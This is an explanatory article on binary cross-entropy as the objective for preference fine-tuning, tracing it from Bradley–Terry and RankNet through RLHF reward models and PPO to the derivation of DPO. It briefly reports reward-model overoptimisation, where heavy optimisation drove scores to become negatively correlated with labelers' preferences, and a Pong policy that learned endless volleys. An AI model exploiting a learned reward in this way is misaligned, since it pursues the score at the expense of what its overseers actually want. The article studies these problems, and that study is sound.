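# Binary cross-entropy on preferred and dispreferred outputs as an objective for preference fine-tuning

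## Preference pairs, the logistic model and cross-entropy, 1952 to 2005

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response a judge preferred. A widely used objective for this stage is binary cross-entropy. It converts the difference between the two responses' scores into a probability that the preferred response wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Developers first applied this objective to reward models, separate networks that score responses. Since 2023 they have also applied it to the language model itself, through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

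The mathematics is much older than preference fine-tuning. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for the probability that one item is preferred to another, and their examples included a tasting of roast pork. In 2005, researchers at Microsoft used binary cross-entropy on pairs of search results to train a neural network to rank them.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these token probabilities. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y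 made of tokens t_1 to t_T:

log π(y | x) = log π(t_1 | x) + log π(t_2 | x, t_1) + … + log π(t_T | x, t_1, …, t_(T−1))

The policy, written π, is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 and log-probability −2.41 (all logarithms here are natural). A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has log-probability −138.6. Long responses therefore tend to have much lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

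### Why ask for comparisons

In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt x. The symbol y_w stands for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one. Lambert points out that the preferred response is only better than the other one, and that both may be correct or both wrong. Some early projects let judges mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which response they preferred.

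One reason to ask for comparisons instead of ratings is that they are easier for the judge. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that subjective judgments of taste, odour or sound are easier when the judge faces few samples at once, and that small sets limit sensory fatigue. Another reason is that people use rating scales differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people who rated the same outputs gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.014, where 1 is perfect. In the aesthetic judgments in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators gave the extreme scores 1 or 5 in 10% of cases, and others in up to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs agreed with one another more than those who scored items singly.

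*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that people made fewer errors when they picked the larger of two items than when they estimated a number for each and the researchers put the numbers in order. This held in all seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. The error rates were 17% for comparing and 46% for estimating with distances between cities, and 6% and 18% with areas of circles. The gap was only 29% against 31% for product taglines, which have no true ranking, so "error" there means disagreement among workers. Comparing was also faster in every experiment. Although any two ratings can be turned into a comparison, these results suggest that ratings do not always hold more information, and that people evidently do not compare by first scoring each item in their heads.

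Each comparison yields only one bit, however, and comparisons are not always better than direct ratings. Shah and colleagues found in theory that comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough, and they recommend a small pilot to check whether it is. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a survey of five raters in which a comparison took 13.89 seconds and a direct rating took 25.32, but agreement improved for some raters and fell for others.

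The format of the question can also change which response judges prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for language-model responses, once with each response shown alone and once with two shown side by side. After conversion into rankings, the two sets of scores conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties in the scores probably explain part of this high rate, but judges also seem to attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. Comparisons are cheap to collect and avoid the problem of judges using a scale differently, but they do not measure the same underlying opinion more accurately than scores do.

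### From comparisons to scores

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn comparisons between items into a score for each item. He assumed that a judge's impression of the quality of an item, such as a handwriting specimen, varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the impressions are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and the share of judgments favouring one item determines the distance between the two typical values. A share of 75% puts them about 0.95 standard deviations apart.

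Bradley and Terry reached a similar place by a shorter road. They gave each item i a positive strength p_i and assumed

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If r_i = log p_i is the item's score, the same assumption reads

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 and 1 at the two ends without reaching them. Thurstone's version uses the cumulative normal curve instead. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) say in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that the two usually give very similar fits, and they credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the first account of the Bradley–Terry formula, in work on chess in the late 1920s.

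The second form depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. This is equivalent to multiplying every strength in the first form by the same factor. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone cannot show whether a whole set of items is good or bad.

Bradley analyses a taste test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of one product. The model's fitted strengths, scaled to sum to 1, were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model therefore predicts that the second variation beats the first 83% of the time, and it did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Nobody compared the third variation with the fourth, but the model can still predict that the third would win 62% of the time, because chains of comparisons link all four variations.

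That convenience requires strong assumptions. One number must capture everything about an item that matters to the judges. Odds must multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. No set of scores can represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Judgments must be independent, and the basic model does not allow ties.

Pooling the preferences of judges who disagree can hide their disagreement. In the roast-pork example, two judges each compared meat from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in 7 of 10. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 wins show no statistically significant difference between the diets, but the disagreement between the judges is significant, and the totals don't describe either judge's preferences.

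In Bradley's experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fitted well, and when it didn't, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Two responses from a language model can differ in accuracy, length, tone and format at once, so the model may not fit comparisons between them as well.

### The loss

Binary cross-entropy measures how well predicted probabilities match labels that take two values. Let z be 1 if the first item of a pair wins and 0 if the second does, and let q be the predicted probability that the first wins. Then

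loss = −z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q)

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is simply the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Under the Bradley–Terry model, q = σ(m), where m is the first score minus the second. Some data sets store the two responses in the order shown and record the winner separately, but for training one can always relabel each pair so that the winner comes first. Every z is then 1, m becomes the margin (the score of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one), and the formula shrinks to

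loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The fixed order loses no information. Swapping the two items flips both the label and the sign of m, and since 1 − σ(−m) = σ(m), the loss is the same.

| Margin | Predicted probability that the preferred response wins | Loss | Fall in loss per small unit of extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
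| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The loss at margin 0 is log 2, about 0.693, which is also the average loss of a model that assigns probability 0.5 to every pair. The last column gives the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin, which equals 1 minus the predicted probability. This gradient is large for pairs the model orders wrongly and close to zero, but never exactly zero, for pairs it already orders correctly with confidence.

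The loss measures how well a model predicts labels. A model can reach a low loss on pairs in which both responses are dreadful if it predicts which one the judges will pick. Thurstone was clear about this limit from the start, writing in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in the law are not proportions of correct judgments but "merely proportions of similar judgments".

Judges do not always agree, and this puts a floor under the loss. Suppose a fraction f of judges prefer the first response of some pair. Over many judgments, the average loss for a prediction q is

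−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

The slope of the average loss with respect to the predicted probability q is (q − f) / (q(1 − q)), where f is the true frequency. The slope is negative when q is below f and positive when q is above it. The average loss is therefore lowest at q = f, and both overconfidence and excessive caution raise it.

With f = 0.7, the lowest possible average loss is 0.611, reached at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. This remaining loss comes from disagreement among the judges. A model that predicts 0.95 for the same pair has an average loss of 0.935, well above the loss from predicting 0.5, even though it ranks the pair as most judges do. A model can therefore order most pairs correctly and still have a high loss.

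The minimum loss of 0.611 applies when every pair splits 70 to 30. If half the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half split evenly, agreement still averages 70%, but the minimum drops to 0.509. These minimums apply to fresh judgments. On a fixed data set with one label per pair, a large enough network can memorise the labels and push the training loss towards zero.

Bradley's taste-test figures give a loss of 0.555 per comparison for the fitted model, against 0.693 for a model that gives each option a probability of one half. Fitting a separate probability to each pair gives 0.552, the lowest loss any prediction could achieve on those data, so nearly all of the fitted model's loss came from disagreement among tasters.

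### RankNet

Bradley and Terry estimated a separate score for each item, so their model could not score an item that had never been compared. This makes it unsuitable for search engines, which must constantly rank new pages, and for language models, whose responses are mostly new. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) replaced the separate scores with a neural network, RankNet, which computes a score from the features of a document and query. It can therefore score documents that were not in its training data.

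The network is trained on pairs of documents returned for the same query. It scores both documents, the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability, and cross-entropy compares that probability with a target. The gradient of the loss is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, multiplied by a factor that depends on both scores. Each step is meant to raise one score relative to the other, and neither score has its own target value.

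The target can be any value from 0 to 1. Burges and colleagues suggested asking several people about each pair and using the share who preferred the first item as the target. They set the target to 0.5 for ties, though training on ties made little difference in a test on artificial data. They also valued the loss because it grows only linearly for badly misordered pairs. A squared error would grow much faster and give mislabelled pairs more influence.

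Burges and colleagues did not regard RankNet as a Bradley–Terry model. They argued that the Bradley–Terry model assumes underlying strengths, which cannot reproduce a ranking where A always beats B and B always beats C. This objection applies only to certain outcomes, and RankNet's own logistic function reaches certainty only when a score difference becomes infinite. For finite scores, the two formulas are the same.

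The main experiment used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with 569 features per document and 3,464,289 training pairs. People had rated the relevance of each document separately, and the pairs were derived from those ratings. Ranking quality was measured over the top 15 results, with 1 being a perfect order. On the test queries, a two-layer RankNet scored 0.488, a one-layer version 0.477, and the best of the four other systems 0.460. The two-layer network took almost six hours to train, compared with 23 minutes for the best of the other systems. Burges and colleagues noted that the cost function works with any differentiable scoring function. It can therefore also be used with a language model modified to output a single number.

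## Cross-entropy for the reward model, reinforcement learning for the policy, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up a two-stage method for learning from human preferences. The first stage uses cross-entropy to train a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared. The second stage trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cross-entropy loss affects the policy only through those scores.

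### Scores for video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Reinforcement learning in these settings takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could watch and score. So people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a reward model trained on those comparisons supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

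The reward model scored each time step, but the person judged the whole clip, so the researchers added up the scores within each clip. If S_1 and S_2 are the two sums, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is σ(S_1 − S_2), and cross-entropy compares this probability with the person's choice. The labels don't show which moment of a clip led to the preference, so the model can learn scores for single steps only from regularities across many clips.

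People could also mark two clips as equally good, or as impossible to compare. Ties got a target of one half, as in RankNet, and the researchers dropped the incomparable pairs. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

q = 0.9 σ(S_1 − S_2) + 0.05

Under the plain logistic model, the chance of a wrong label shrinks towards zero as the difference in scores grows, but people make some mistakes even on easy pairs. With the adjustment, q never falls below 0.05, so the loss on a single pair cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. At a margin of −5, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.993 without the adjustment and only 0.107 with it. A label that contradicts a very confident prediction therefore has little influence on the reward model.

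With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The method did badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. As the policy changed, it reached situations the early clips had not covered, where the reward model's scores were unreliable. The same problem came up again with language models.

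### Reward models for text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. To build the reward model, they took the language model and added a linear function of its final internal representation, with random initial weights, that outputs a single number. Labelers picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. If the labeler picks response b, the loss is

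loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)) ]

With two responses instead of four, this is the binary cross-entropy −log σ(r_w − r_l).

About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the model's writing. Labelers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, though labelers still preferred the results to summaries written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labelers may have checked for copying as a shortcut. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labelers only 46% of the time. The reward model can't correct this kind of mismatch, because its loss only measures how well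 it predicts the labels.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labelers much more closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a reward model with the two-response loss. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so after training the team shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

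The largest reward model in the main experiments, with 6.7 billion parameters, also worked on news articles, which were not in its training data. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary with an edit that made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

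### Several ranked responses per prompt

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, extended the method from summaries to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labelers to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

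loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

These pairs are far from independent, because with nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, a single pass used each response in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. Each prompt then contributes one averaged update, and the network processes each response only once. Accuracy and log loss on validation data both improved considerably.

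To check whether the reward model had fitted the habits of particular labelers, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group's preferences and 72.4% on those of labelers in the training groups. The drop is small, so most of what the reward models learned was common to the labelers. But the labelers were all hired for the same project, so the test doesn't cover people in general.

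The reward model's 72.4% accuracy is close to the 72.6% rate at which two labelers agreed with each other, but the best possible accuracy may be higher. If labelers judge independently, someone who knew the majority view on every pair could predict a single labeler's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if every pair splits in the same proportion. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the reward model is near the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

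The basic design has lasted. Lambert, writing in November 2026, describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on its representation of the last token, usually trained for one pass through the data. Meta's Llama 2 team tried a variant that subtracted a larger number from the margin when the labeler's preference was stronger, so that those pairs needed a bigger gap in scores, but the Llama 3 team dropped this after seeing diminishing gains.

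### The objective for the policy

Once the reward model is ready, its weights stay fixed and the second stage begins. The objective is to maximise the average score of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

E stands for an average over prompts x from the data set and, in the first term, responses y sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is usually the policy's own starting point, a model already fine-tuned on example responses. The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's responses:

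KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y sampled from π

The whole objective is therefore the average of an adjusted score,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

If β is 0.1 and the policy has made a response 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the response's score drops by 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46. Differences in score are log-odds, so this drop offsets the advantage of a response that wins 61% of comparisons with another.

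Adding a constant to every score does not change which policy is best, so the missing zero point is harmless here. The scale does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. They tested the second reason by training policies with different values of β against an early reward model. With light optimisation, labelers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, the labelers' preferences fell far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with those preferences. In the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged style, and the researchers relied on the penalty for departing from the reference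 model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### The policy gradient

Maximising this objective requires its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ. For one prompt, and leaving out the penalty for now, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y)

The reward model is fixed, so only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

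∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ], with y sampled from π_θ

The sum has too many terms to compute, but the last form is an average, so a sample of responses is enough to estimate it. Each sampled response contributes the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its score.

The penalty adds a complication because log(π_θ / π_ref) itself depends on θ. Differentiating it produces an extra term, −β E[∇log π_θ(y|x)]. This term is zero, because it equals −β times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The full gradient is then

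∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ], with R treated as a plain number

By the same argument, subtracting a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt, from R does not change the average gradient, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that if the log-ratio penalty goes directly into the loss and software differentiates it, the result is the term that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. In their experiments on mathematics problems, this version made training unstable at several values of β, while the version with the log-ratio inside the reward stayed stable.

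The derivation also requires the responses to come from the current policy, because each response must enter the average in proportion to its current probability. Responses from an older policy, or from people, appear in different proportions, so their unweighted average estimates the gradient of a different objective. In principle, one can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the source. This correction is very unreliable for long responses. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the current policy, the weight is about 17,000, and a few such responses will dominate the batch average.

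Cross-entropy on a reward model has no such requirement, because it averages over a fixed set of labeled pairs that remains the right one however much the reward model changes.

### PPO

Generating long responses is slow, so practitioners want to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. To address this, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no additional gain.

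PPO also uses a value model, which predicts at each token the reward still to come, and this prediction serves as a baseline. The score arrives only at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The usual training setup involves at least four models, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists. The memory figures below are for models with 7 billion parameters each and follow from the estimates in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

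| Model | Role | Changes during training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates responses | Yes | 126 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the remaining reward | Yes | 126 GB |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | No | 14 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the penalty | No | 14 GB |

The total memory is 280 GB, compared with 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning of the policy alone. Neither figure includes the memory for intermediate results. Time was also a problem, as the reinforcement learning stage took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues.

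### Why reinforcement learning seemed necessary

The main alternative at the time was supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example responses written by people. Stiennon and colleagues saw several problems with it. It does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate bad examples along with good ones. And a model trained only on human text can perform poorly when it has to continue from its own output.

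Preference data consists of judgments about finished text. Sampling tokens is a discrete step, so ordinary differentiation cannot carry a gradient from the reward model's score back through the sampled text to the policy. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it uses only the score and the gradient of the text's log-probability under the policy.

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time.

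These comparisons support the two-stage method as a whole, but they provide little evidence on whether reinforcement learning was essential to it. The supervised models had never been trained on the preference data, so the advantage could come from the data, the algorithm or both. Stiennon and colleagues said they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison. They also attributed about a third of the gap at 6.7 billion parameters to differences in length. The objective has a closed-form optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 to check how close PPO came to the best policy for an artificial reward. In 2023, DPO used that optimum to train a language model directly on preference pairs.

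### Reward models that reason before they judge

Researchers have continued to develop the loss for training reward models. A standard reward model takes a response and immediately outputs a number. Generative reward models first write out reasoning about the response, which might help on difficult questions. Several teams trained them with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the human label and 0 otherwise. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, used the Bradley–Terry likelihood instead.

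In their design, the scorer writes reasoning o about a response y, and then gets a question such as "Is this response good?" The score is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes". Different samples of reasoning lead to different probabilities, so the strength of a response is an average over all the reasoning the scorer might write:

p(y) = E[ p(Yes | y, o) ], with o sampled from the scorer

P(y_w beats y_l) = p(y_w) / (p(y_w) + p(y_l))

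The loss is still the negative logarithm of this probability, but it now contains logarithms of averages, so averaging the simple loss over samples of reasoning gives a different result. If two samples lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of their average is −0.69, while the average of their logarithms is −1.20. The common remedy of optimising the average of the logarithms, as a lower bound on the logarithm of the average, fails here because the denominator enters the log-likelihood with a minus sign, which turns its lower bound into an upper bound.

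Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient directly. It has the form

∇loss = −(1 − P) × ( ∇log p(y_w) − ∇log p(y_l) )

The first factor is the same as in the ordinary loss: one minus the probability given to the human choice. For the rest, they sample n pieces of reasoning for each response and use

∇log p(y) ≈ Σ_i w_i ( ∇log p(Yes | y, o_i) + ∇log p(o_i | y) ), where w_i = p(Yes | y, o_i) / Σ_j p(Yes | y, o_j)

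The first term in the brackets trains the final judgment and the second trains the reasoning. If four samples give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Training favours reasoning that led to approval when the response is the preferred one and discourages it when the response is the dispreferred one. The estimate approaches the true gradient as n grows, though the experiments used only four samples. The experiments updated the reasoning through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is similar to PPO but compares samples with one another instead of using a value model, so the implementation departs somewhat from the formula.

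The tests measured accuracy on held-out preference pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, the new method reached 70.4% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics. GRPO with the simple agreement reward reached 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7%, and generally did worse than a standard reward model without reasoning.

Against that standard reward model, the gains were smaller. With Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.5% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 58.7% to 61.4% on instruction following and from 77.2% to 81.6% on mathematics. The helpfulness and harmlessness test had 1,000 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that gain could be chance. The gain on mathematics is more convincing, but it requires the model to generate up to 1,000 tokens for each response it scores. The experiments did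 not test whether the better scorer leads to a better policy.

Removing the factor 1 − P reduced accuracy more than removing the reasoning did. Accuracy fell to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and 62.1% on mathematics, well below the standard reward model. Without the factor, every pair counts equally, including those the scorer already orders correctly with confidence. Much of the method's advantage over earlier generative reward models thus seems to come from weighting pairs by this factor, which binary cross-entropy has always done.

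## Applying the loss to the language model itself, 2023

In May 2023, two groups of researchers published methods for training a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Google's SLiC-HF came first, and Stanford University's Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) followed later that month. DPO trains the language model itself with the cross-entropy loss used for reward models.

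A policy already gives every response a log-probability, so a simple direct method is to treat that number as the score. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, did this with a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_target | x)

Zhao and colleagues set the required lead δ to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised loss on a target text, which keeps the policy near its starting point. They first trained directly on comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected of other models' summaries. The loss fell, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer. A second, more stable version sampled eight summaries per post from the fine-tuned model itself and used a separate ranking model with 11 billion parameters to pick the preferred and dispreferred summaries.

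In 66% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter model trained the second way to those of Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model. The smaller model's summaries were slightly longer, and at equal length the two models did about equally well. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, calls SLiC-HF the first modern method of this kind, though it did not catch on.

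The researchers choose the margin δ in the hinge loss. In DPO, the right gap between two responses instead follows from the objective that PPO maximises.

### The best policy for a given reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reinforcement learning objective. For one prompt x and a fixed reward r, with responses y sampled from π, the task is to

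maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum fixes that. Let

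Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ) − log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. To get π*, we multiply each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the score, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

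Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the best policy produces B more often than C, even though C has the higher score, because C was unlikely under the reference model. At β = 0.5, the scores have more weight, and the best policy produces C more often than B.

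Researchers knew of this formula well before DPO, but could not easily use it to build a policy because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens alone.

### From reward to policy and back

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

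The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does, and negative if the policy makes it less likely. For the three responses in the table, with β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the original scores minus log Z, which is 0.77, so the gaps between them are still 1.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, only those gaps matter. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

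P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The sum over 10^470 responses cancels, leaving only four probabilities in the formula, each of which a language model can compute. The sum would not cancel if the two responses were to different prompts.

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and to apply binary cross-entropy:

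loss = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the reward-model loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), with implicit rewards in place of the outputs of a separate network. Minimizing it is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation of a Bradley–Terry model. No second training stage is needed, because the policy that defines the implicit reward is also the best policy for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for rankings of more than two responses, but Lambert says practitioners use it far less.

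### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO learns its reward through a policy, whose probabilities must sum to 1, while a separate reward model can output any number for any response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this apparent restriction on the rewards DPO can learn is harmless.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. That difference is the same for every response to a given prompt, so equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same best policy.

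The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof starts from any reward r and its best policy π*. Subtracting β log Z(x) from r gives β log(π*/π_ref), which is equivalent to r because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

Each class also contains only one such reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x), then π′ would equal π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. Requiring probabilities to sum to 1 therefore only fixes the reward's zero point for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine anyway.

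The proof assumes the policy can be any probability distribution. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set each probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward closest to the true reward among those the model can represent, and that which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

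Their example has three responses with true scores 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The implicit reward of the first response minus that of the third is βθ. If nearly all the comparisons are between these two, the loss is lowest when βθ is close to the true difference of 1. But a positive θ makes the second response, the best one, less likely.

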